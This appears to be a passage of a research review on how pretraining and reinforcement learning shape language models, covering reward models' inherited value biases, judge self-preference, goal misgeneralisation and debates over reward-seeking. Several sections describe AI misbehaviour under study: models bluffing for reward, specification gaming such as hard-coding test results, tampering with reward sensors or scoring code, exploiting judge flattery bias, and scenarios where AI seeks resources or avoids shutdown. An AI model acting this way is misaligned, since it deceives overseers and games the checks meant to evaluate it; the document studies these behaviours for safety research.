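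On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the model had ranked highly from the start. These effects partly cancelled out. Except in the smallest model tested this way, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly during RL, while extra pretraining often raised it.

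Bansal and colleagues found a similar relationship with pass@k itself. The more problems a base model solved within k attempts, the more it solved after RL. Pass@k takes little compute to measure, but it describes the whole set of problems and could not have separated their failed early runs from the successful ones.

It is also hard to predict the rest of a run from how it begins. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first fifth of real training runs, along with their settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best language model scored 0.43 on RL rewards and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. No method reliably identified failing runs in advance. The curve for a rare behaviour can look flat whether or not the behaviour will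 ever take off.

A forecast can be much more precise when the choice is between two known behaviours. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether short programs contained a bug. The answer "correct" always received a reward of b, even if the program was faulty. The answer "buggy" received a reward of r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, honesty has the higher expected reward on faulty programs when p × r is greater than b. They measured p before RL and tested the rule on models of 1.5 billion to about 4 billion parameters, using programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with p × r / b above 1 ended with a model that nearly always bluffed.

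When the ratio was just below 1, the result depended on which of two changes happened faster. Bluffs became more common, which left fewer honest attempts to learn from, but those attempts also became more accurate. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs on one logic task fell towards bluffing and then recovered. In four other runs, the honest answer was rewarded at random with the same average reward, and all four collapsed. The starting success rate therefore predicts the outcome well except near the threshold, where the chest models were also hardest to predict.

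### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

How often a behaviour succeeds also depends on which problems developers choose for RL. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both the pretraining and the RL problems. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran RL on easier or harder sets of problems. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

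On problems like those in pretraining, RL improved the success rate of single attempts but not pass@128, as the selection view predicts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by as much as 42 percentage points. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were far too hard for the base model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two sides of the dispute had been studying problems at different levels of difficulty.

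They also tested how much of a setting a model must see in pretraining before RL can carry longer solutions over to it. The models learned problems of every length in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. RL did not carry the longer solutions over when the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. The models needed only the simplest examples of the new setting, but 1% of the 10-billion-token corpus is 100 million tokens.

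*Select and Improve* points to a stricter limit. In its main experiment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. Before RL, the model imitated solutions that used one method or a random mixture of both.

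When the model had both methods available, RL quickly taught it which to use for each kind of problem, and its accuracy on longer problems rose from 47% to 96%. A model that had seen only the forward method stayed at about 11% on problems that called for working backwards. RL also improved a method the model already had, but only when it practised on harder problems. For a model that had seen only the backward method, practising on long problems raised accuracy on long problems suited to that method from 39% to 96%, while practising on short ones lowered it to 26%.

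The paper reports no new strategies emerging during RL. Its runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, with three runs per condition. A model that had spent 20 passes imitating one method probably had a successful-group count close to zero for the other. RL did not find the missing method in these runs, but the experiment doesn't show whether much more training would have been enough.

To tell such cases apart before training, Qu proposes measuring how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step when told to. If both are high, RL should make the existing solutions more frequent. If only the steps are reliable, the model needs practice in combining them, and if some steps are missing, it needs to learn those first. In Qu's experiments, the frequency of complete solutions accounted for most of the predictive power, and Qu acknowledges that measuring the steps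 has not yet been shown to improve the predictions.

Even that better measurement can miss a rare behaviour. Before RL, Gemma looked no more promising than the Qwen models on the held-out problems. It succeeded by chance a few times on the practice problems, roughly once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, a test of 9,600 attempts, the number Qu used, would find no successes about 64% of the time. To predict whether RL can find a behaviour, researchers may need to sample the base model about as many times as the RL run will.

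### What survives of each position

The selection view is right when the reward is sparse and the right behaviour is too rare to sample within the training budget. In those cases, RL strengthens what the model already does and can make the rare behaviour rarer. The view is also right that RL with plain outcome rewards needs a first success to learn from, which in a language model usually comes from pretraining or imitation.

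The stronger claim, that the base model's repertoire sets a fixed ceiling, does not hold. In the chest game, the apparent ceiling moved when the budget grew, and the successful runs learned to switch at obstacles where reward had never reinforced switching. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give a clearer case of construction. As in the symbol-rewriting experiment, pretraining taught their model only single steps. They then set problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long to fit in the permitted answer. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each.

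RL taught the model to merge steps. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model learned to turn "bae" straight into "a". No pretraining example showed a merged step. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check that the merged steps were valid. Merged steps began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps after about 12,500, so a short run would have missed them. The main result also held for Qwen3-4B on problems about simplifying logic circuits.

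This result and the transfer across obstacles support the view that reward builds new behaviour, but they don't show that more RL reliably produces new abilities. The way Abdulsalam and colleagues' models had learned the single steps affected which shortcuts they found, and in the other experiments RL often had nothing to reinforce because an ingredient was missing. Dense rewards can supply some of what is missing, but only if someone knows what partial progress looks like.

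Nobody has shown where the threshold lies for a frontier model. Such a model has far more related skills than a chess-playing network, so one success might spread much further, or thousands of competing habits might outweigh it. A developer could test this by inventing a few hundred procedures that appear nowhere on the internet and making several copies of one large base model. The developer would train each copy on a different amount of text about the procedures, from none to 1% of a short extra stage of pretraining. They would then estimate the successful-group count for every procedure, publish the forecasts, and run RL with budgets well below, near and well above the predicted threshold.

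If the model began improving rapidly on the procedures at the threshold the count predicted, the ceiling in a large model would also depend mostly on the budget. If many procedures stayed unlearned far above the threshold, that would support the selection view. If the model learned them far below it, it would have to be using related skills that the count leaves out. Testing the trained model on longer combinations, and giving the base model many more attempts at them, would show whether the trained model had learned a general method.

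The test would need several runs at each budget, since one run near the threshold is weak evidence. Putting hundreds of procedures into each run would not fully replace repeated runs. The chest models learned either all nine rules or none, so hundreds of procedures that share a mechanism might amount to a single trial.

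## What learned reward models inherit from pretraining

In the chest game, a few lines of code determined whether an attempt had succeeded. When developers use a reward model instead, pretraining can shape the reward as well as the policy, because the reward model usually starts as a language model.

### From comparisons to scores

When a language model reads a prompt x and an answer y, it computes a long list of numbers, its hidden representation h(x, y), from which it would normally predict the next token. Developers replace the prediction layer with a list of weights u, and the score is the weighted sum

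r(x, y) = u · h(x, y).

Each training example contains an answer that people chose, y⁺, and one that they rejected, y⁻. Training reduces the Bradley–Terry loss, named after two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the choice people made:

loss = log(1 + e^(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)])).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the reward model learns which answer people liked better, not whether either was good.

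People can compare only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one comparison changes the score of an answer ȳ that nobody compared. If training adjusts only the weights u, the change is approximately

Δr(ȳ) = η × g × h(ȳ) · [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)],

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice. The score of ȳ rises if its representation is more like that of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. People supply the comparison, but the pretrained network determines which answers count as alike.

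Suppose a network represents each attempt to open the chest by two numbers, one for neatness and one for whether the lid opened. People compare two successful attempts with the key and choose the neater one. The chosen attempt is (1, 1) and the other is (0, 1), so the difference is (1, 0). With η = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the score of a neat attempt that leaves the chest shut, at (1, 0), rises by 0.05. The comparison also can change the score for smashing the lid with a hammer, though neither attempt used one. If the network represents the smashed lid as merely untidy, at (0, 1), its score stays the same. If text about burglars has led the network to place it at (−1, 1), its score falls by 0.05.

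Developers usually train the whole network, which changes the representations too, but the reward model still visibly inherits from pretraining, and much of what it inherits is useful. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The reward models ranked every paraphrase correctly. An alternative design, which scores an answer by how much training has raised the probability of its exact tokens, ranked only about 2% correctly.

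Reward models also inherit skills from the models they are built on. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and according to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models ten times the size.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for inherited values by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while the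 one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, four built on Gemma 2 and six on the Llama 3 family. They used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", relate to individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", relate to other people. The reward models scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

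When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just favouring certain words regardless of the question.

The effect sizes, measured as the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, were 0.40 to 0.43, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random result from the group that ranked a category higher would beat one from the other group about 61% of the time. Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens in the shared vocabulary. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

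A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. With positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed with negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher with both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a general tendency to favor those words than a value.

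Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, whereas no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion, so size could have explained some of the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore examined the underlying language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to 82 agency and communion nouns, in both their instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions.

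They also compared the two families without choosing words in advance. If p is the probability of a token under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the comparison score is

½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The logarithms measure how strongly the models disagree, and the weight in front removes junk tokens that neither model would write. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered those words. When they compared the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

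### Whether more comparisons remove the bias

The open reward models came from several developers who used different training methods, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings for both. The data came from Skywork, which had about 77,000 comparisons, and from a larger dataset, from which they took subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons.

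On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed during training, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. The final gap was smaller when the models were trained on more comparisons, and it had roughly closed at around 100,000.

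Comparisons pulled both models towards a common ranking, which suggests that enough of them might remove the bias inherited from the starting network. But when Christian and colleagues repeated the training with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap from the other two remained at the largest amount of data. On the Skywork comparisons, the gap seemed to widen during training, which is hard to explain if comparisons simply dilute the initial bias.

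Reward models that another group built on Gemma and Llama are further evidence that the bias lasts. They still showed a marked gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, they were trained with a special method that preserves the network's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the bias too. A large dataset therefore does not always remove the bias, but this case does not show whether the bias would survive the same amount of ordinary training.

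The formula from Razin and colleagues suggests why both outcomes are possible. A comparison changes the score of an unseen answer only if that answer's representation overlaps with the difference between the representations of the two compared answers. Comparisons of computer programs may therefore have little effect on how the model ranks "freedom" and "love". If so, the number of comparisons relevant to a value matters more than the total number. Christian and colleagues did not test this. They also trained small add-ons to each network instead of all its parameters, which may have preserved more of the original preferences.

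Most of the evidence concerns one-word answers and a few dimensions of value. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but those are still much shorter than a page of advice. The 2026 study did not use the reward models for RL, so it does not show how much of the bias would reach a finished assistant.

### How one prior can count twice

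If the policy and the reward model come from the same base model, that model's preferences can affect RL through both the KL penalty and the reward.

The 2025 study hints at this. Most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. Positive words tend to be more common, and adjusting for this weakened the effect of frequency for prompts about the best thing, but not for prompts about the worst. Christian and colleagues suggested that the influence of word frequency might come from the base model, and asked how it would interact with the KL penalty.

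The following derivation is an illustration and not a measurement of any real system. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, and let s(y) be the score that people's preferences alone would justify. Suppose the reward model adds a multiple α of the base model's log-probability:

r(y) = s(y) + α log π₀(y).

The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the reward gives

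π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(s(y)/β).

The prior's exponent is 1 when α = 0, and 3 when α = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

Suppose the base model answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 40%, and people like the two answers equally. With a clean reward, the trained model keeps those proportions. With the leak, the ratio becomes 0.6³ to 0.4³, or 77% to 23%. The change is much larger when the starting ratio is more lopsided, with nine to one becoming 729 to one.

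People's preferences could correct the imbalance, but they would have to be stronger. For "Freedom" to draw level with "Love", its score s would have to be higher by (α + β) × log(0.6/0.4), which is 0.12 with the leak and 0.04 without it. Lowering β to weaken the penalty reduces the required advantage, but not below α × log(0.6/0.4).

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a deliberate version of this. Their reward is only the base model's log-probability, which corresponds to α = 1 with no contribution from people, so the exponent is 1 + 1/β. Training then concentrates the policy on the answers to which the base model already gave the highest probability. This can help when those answers are also the best. In their tests, choosing the most probable of many sampled answers often improved accuracy on reasoning tasks.

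Nobody has shown that real reward models contain a term proportional to the base model's log-probability of the whole answer. The preferences they inherit may take another form, and training on comparisons could remove such a term or even reverse its sign. If the reward model and the policy start from different base models, the reward model inherits the preferences of its own base rather than the policy's.

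A reward model can also be less useful for RL when it starts from a different base than the policy. *RewardBench 2* ran RL with 17 reward models on a policy called Tulu 3 8B. Several reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy when they had started from a different base. Some of these had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its pretraining with Tulu and differs only in later training. The benchmark scores still predicted how well a reward model would pick the best of 16 finished answers, so the problem was specific to RL.

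### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that an accurate reward model can still train a language model poorly, because the size of the differences between its scores matters too.

Suppose a policy writes three answers to a question equally often. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. Another scores the same answers 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The best answer scores 0.01 above the average under the accurate model and 0.2 above it under the flawed one, so at first its probability rises twenty times as fast under the flawed model. If training continues long enough, though, the flawed model will lead the policy to the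 second-best answer, which it scores highest.

Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers that the starting policy actually writes. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum training time rises tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. The same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another, because the two policies produce different answers. The theorem about training time covers general language models, but the results that compare reward models assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer. All of these results, including the theorem, assume exact gradients.

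The experiments used an existing high-quality reward model in place of human preferences. Five other reward models were trained to imitate it, and a sixth was made to rank all answers exactly as it did but with smaller differences between their scores. All six were then used for RL on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The sixth had 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The other five correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63.

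The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. There were only six reward models, one of them designed to have low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general. In the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under these models and could start to fall.

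In tests with public reward models and several starting policies, the best reward model varied from policy to policy. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) likewise notes that a reward model with a higher benchmark score does not necessarily produce a better model after RL.

### When a language model is the judge

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, prompting them to compare answers or check an answer against a list of criteria. This needs no training on human comparisons, so the judge's existing preferences directly affect the score.

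Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models are lenient when judging their own work. They had twelve models from 2025 write computer programs and judge whether each program would pass a set of tests. They knew the real results, so they could count how often a judge passed a program that had failed. They divided each judge's rate of such errors on its own programs by its rate on programs from unrelated models.

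The ratio was 20 for GPT-5 and about 6 for a smaller OpenAI model. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model, so the Qwen model was, if anything, slightly stricter with its own output. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares two fairly small error rates. On a test of following simple instructions, the ratios were closer to 1, and only two judges showed a statistically clear bias.

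*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that in many such studies, a judge may favour its own text because that text is better. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only failures. Their ratio still need not reflect favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when checking one. Such shared misunderstandings would be a serious weakness in RL, since a judge related to the policy would tend to miss the mistakes that the policy makes.

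On a medical benchmark with many subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining judges from five model families reduced the bias in the instruction-following test but did not remove it.

Judges can also favour a style regardless of who wrote the answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with people's on answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time. Three commercial language models used as judges preferred the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time. Across the study, reward models and judges preferred longer answers 60% of the time and answers laid out as lists 89.5% of the time. The models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases.

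The human comparisons used to train reward models can also contribute to these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the comparisons behind the four reward models in their study and found that when only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this to favor structure for its own sake. Comparisons may also explain why the reward models in the 2025 vocabulary search gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that raters reject.

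A human reader might tolerate a judge's small preference for long answers, but RL reinforces whatever raises the score. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a policy may learn to exploit such a bias instead of writing better answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced biases in reward models by adding training comparisons in which the answer that exaggerated the favored trait lost. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general benchmark barely changed.

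*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct a reward model's bias toward length, RL may instead increase flattery or a confident tone, which also tend to raise the score. It also cites experiments in which two methods of correcting for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

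## Whether pretraining or reward decides what a model wants

The chest learner may be trying to get chests open, trying to get a high score, or playing the role of a helpful locksmith. As long as these motives lead to the same actions, they get the same reward, so the learner's inductive bias determines which one it ends up with.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty lets us quantify this. Suppose a base model writes 90% of its answers as the locksmith and 10% as a score-chaser. If a reward model scores all the answers equally, the best policy keeps that ratio. Now suppose the score-chaser's answers each earn 0.95 and the locksmith's each earn 0.90. With β = 0.1, the best policy still answers as the locksmith about 85% of the time. With β = 0.01, that falls to about 6%.

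The prior therefore decides when motives earn equal rewards, and reward can overturn it when they don't. Much of the disagreement about what models want is about which case is more common in real training. (Real motives are also less tidy than these two characters, since a network may have several at once.)

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed how such a tie can go wrong in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

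When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and the agents had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but the intended goal does not. They expect a network to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one when the substitute is simpler to learn or gives more frequent feedback.

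A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), compared such an agent with a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and the baseline in 55.5%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In the original experiment, the agents missed the coin less often than they would have if they couldn't see it, so it may have attracted them slightly.

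A maze experiment isolates inductive bias more cleanly. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from how the network learned. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned a reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

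A small difference in reward can decide which of two otherwise equally rewarded goals an agent learns. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. In that mixture, an agent that ignored coins but hit about half of them by accident would have lost only about 1% of its total reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, though. Agents trained to find cheese near one corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

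These agents had no pretraining, so their inductive bias came from the network, the training algorithm and the images. A language model can already write as a locksmith, a burglar or an AI that cheats on its tests before RL begins, so its bias can involve characters and intentions as well as colours and directions.

### Reward as an updater

A well-trained RL agent need not want reward, even though textbooks often describe its job as maximising reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) credits this point to the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. A model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or representing reward internally.

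The argument for this view starts from the fact that the training algorithm uses the reward, but the network does not need to receive it as an input. Suppose the chest learner opens a chest while attending to the lid and the hammer. The update strengthens the processing that led from the lid and the hammer to the blow. It strengthens a thought about the score only if that thought helped produce the action. On this account, what a learner already thinks about when it earns a reward determines which values it forms.

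This also weakens the common argument that training must produce something that wants a high score because it keeps whatever scores highly. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If every open chest earns a reward of 1, selecting for a high score also selects for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution, which optimised for reproductive success but produced people who tend to care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have.

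A learner with settled values might even avoid learning to want reward. Suppose it discovers that pressing the lid sensor by hand also earns a reward of 1. If it cares about open chests, it may foresee that a few rewarded presses would train it to stop opening them, and so leave the sensor alone. Similarly, many people avoid heroin because they know how rewarding it would be and expect it to crowd out everything else they care about.

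*Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme built on these ideas, proposes that RL produces many values in the same learner. A "shard" is a part of the network that becomes active in certain situations and steers behaviour because it led to reward in the past. In one example, a baby puts a lollipop in its mouth and the taste of sugar triggers a reward. The brain can't identify exactly which processing in the last half-minute led to the reward, so it strengthens much of it, and the child comes to value several things that went with the sugar.

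As the learner becomes more capable, its shards start to bargain with each other. The overview describes someone who turns down a place at a top law school because they expect it to strengthen an egotistical streak they dislike in themselves. A model with one fixed goal would have no reason to turn down the place if the degree served that goal. If the theory is right, developers should be able to instill some of the values they want fairly easily, but the model would form other values too.

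The overview acknowledges that the theory cannot explain well how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they age, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment. It also says that the attempt will probably not succeed. The CoinRun experiment gives some loose support to the idea of several values, because the part of the network that chose moves and the part that forecast reward had learned different substitute goals.

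Supporters of the updater view distinguish two kinds of "reward hacking" to argue that language models that cheat on tests don't contradict it. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. In reward optimisation, the model pursues the score for its own sake, perhaps by changing the code that calculates it. Given the choice, a reward optimiser would reliably take the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without the reward. Supporters regard nearly all the cheating seen so far as specification gaming, which is compatible with the updater view.

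However, they have dropped one of their original arguments. The argument was that a learner cannot come to want reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is, and that by the time it finds out, it will already have formed other values. This may be true of a child or a robot that starts with no knowledge. But a language model has read about RL, graders and cheating AIs before it receives its first reward, so it may already have reward-focused thoughts that training can strengthen.

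### What selection could still do

Critics accept that reward can strengthen only what a learner does or thinks, but they still expect selection to be powerful. A policy that pursues reward earns as much as one that tries to complete the task when completing the task earns the most reward, and it earns more when something else does. Rewards are rarely perfect, so the policy that pursues reward should usually have at least a small advantage.

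Under the two-action learning rule, if one option beats the other by δ instead of by 1, learning takes 1/δ times as long. With an advantage of 0.05, a reward-seeking policy that starts out in 10% of attempts reaches even odds after about 132 units of training. If it starts out in 0.1% of attempts, it needs about 10,000 units. So both sides could be right about different training runs, depending on how often the base model thinks about its grader, how much that helps and how long training lasts.

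A second objection is that an algorithm with no goal of its own can produce a learner that acts as if it has one. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. A network that receives its recent rewards as input, and is trained while the reward moves back and forth many times, learns to change levers after a few failures. It keeps doing so after training has stopped and its parameters are fixed. The models in the chest game behaved similarly when they switched tools after the familiar one failed.

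The lever network follows reward across changing conditions, which is close to this report's definition of wanting reward. But it may be using past payouts only as evidence of which lever works. A researcher could test this by giving the network a way to make the display show a payout without pulling either lever.

The same ambiguity affects the chest. When the lid opens, a sensor registers it, a program writes a 1 into the computer's memory, and the training algorithm changes the network. A policy could steer towards any of these events. Some critics therefore expect sufficiently thorough training to find policies that tamper with the sensor or the memory, though they agree that trained agents may not care about "reward" as such. If the learner tries tampering and it works, training will strengthen that behaviour.

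This brings the dispute back to the problem of rare behaviours. A language model is more likely than most learners to generate the idea of tampering, because it learned such ideas in pretraining.

### Where niceness comes from

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts that today's language models are mostly nice and argues that RL did not make them so. Imagine seeing a man called Ahmed waiting in a queue for ice cream. You learn how to get ice cream, but you have no reason to join him unless you already want some or want to fit in. Pretraining works differently. When a model learns to predict the next word of a kind reply, it also becomes more likely to write that word itself, and no desire to imitate comes into it. (Byrnes thinks that people, by contrast, imitate each other because of motives that ultimately come from reward in the brain.)

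According to Byrnes, a model that imitates human text picks up human habits and desires along with human skills. Kind behaviour in internet text is seldom part of a plan to betray someone, so kind behaviour from a pretrained model usually isn't either. Byrnes then uses pie charts without numbers to consider how later training affects this favourable mix. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 45% of a base model's behaviour is nice and stays nice, 5% is nice until an opportunity for betrayal arises, and 50% is incoherent or bad-tempered.

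RL from human feedback removes most of the bad-tempered half. But raters can't distinguish lasting niceness from the kind that precedes a betrayal, so both grow in proportion, to 90% and 10%. The two are again tied on reward, so the prior determines their ratio. RL with verifiable rewards then selects for success at a task by whatever means work. Byrnes expects this to favour ruthlessness, so that each gain in competence brings a worse mix of motives. Better-designed tasks could reduce this effect, but Byrnes does not know whether they could eliminate it.

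Byrnes's evidence for this last step is fairly thin. It consists of a general argument about ruthless agents and reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. Some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating, so flawed rewards could explain those reports. If cheating were never rewarded, nice and ruthless policies might again earn equal rewards, and the mix of the two need not change. Byrnes replies that an AI could pursue almost any aim better by gathering power and copying itself. That is a serious worry about capable agents with access to the outside world, but such plans would earn no extra reward in a closed mathematics exercise.

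### Changing what a model reads about AI

If a model's character comes from text, different text should produce a different character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary data. The second learned from data filtered with a word list to remove most discussion of AI. The filter flagged about 9% of the data from the main stage of pretraining. The other two learned from the ordinary data plus about 1% of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

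The researchers measured each model's alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays an AI assistant, by giving it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned option always offered something useful for many purposes, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503.

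| Documents about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices in covered scenarios | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents, AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even in scenarios they had not covered, while those about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not extend to new scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI also worked better than filtering out discussion of AI. Many of these documents showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the model trained on the filtered data had seen hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

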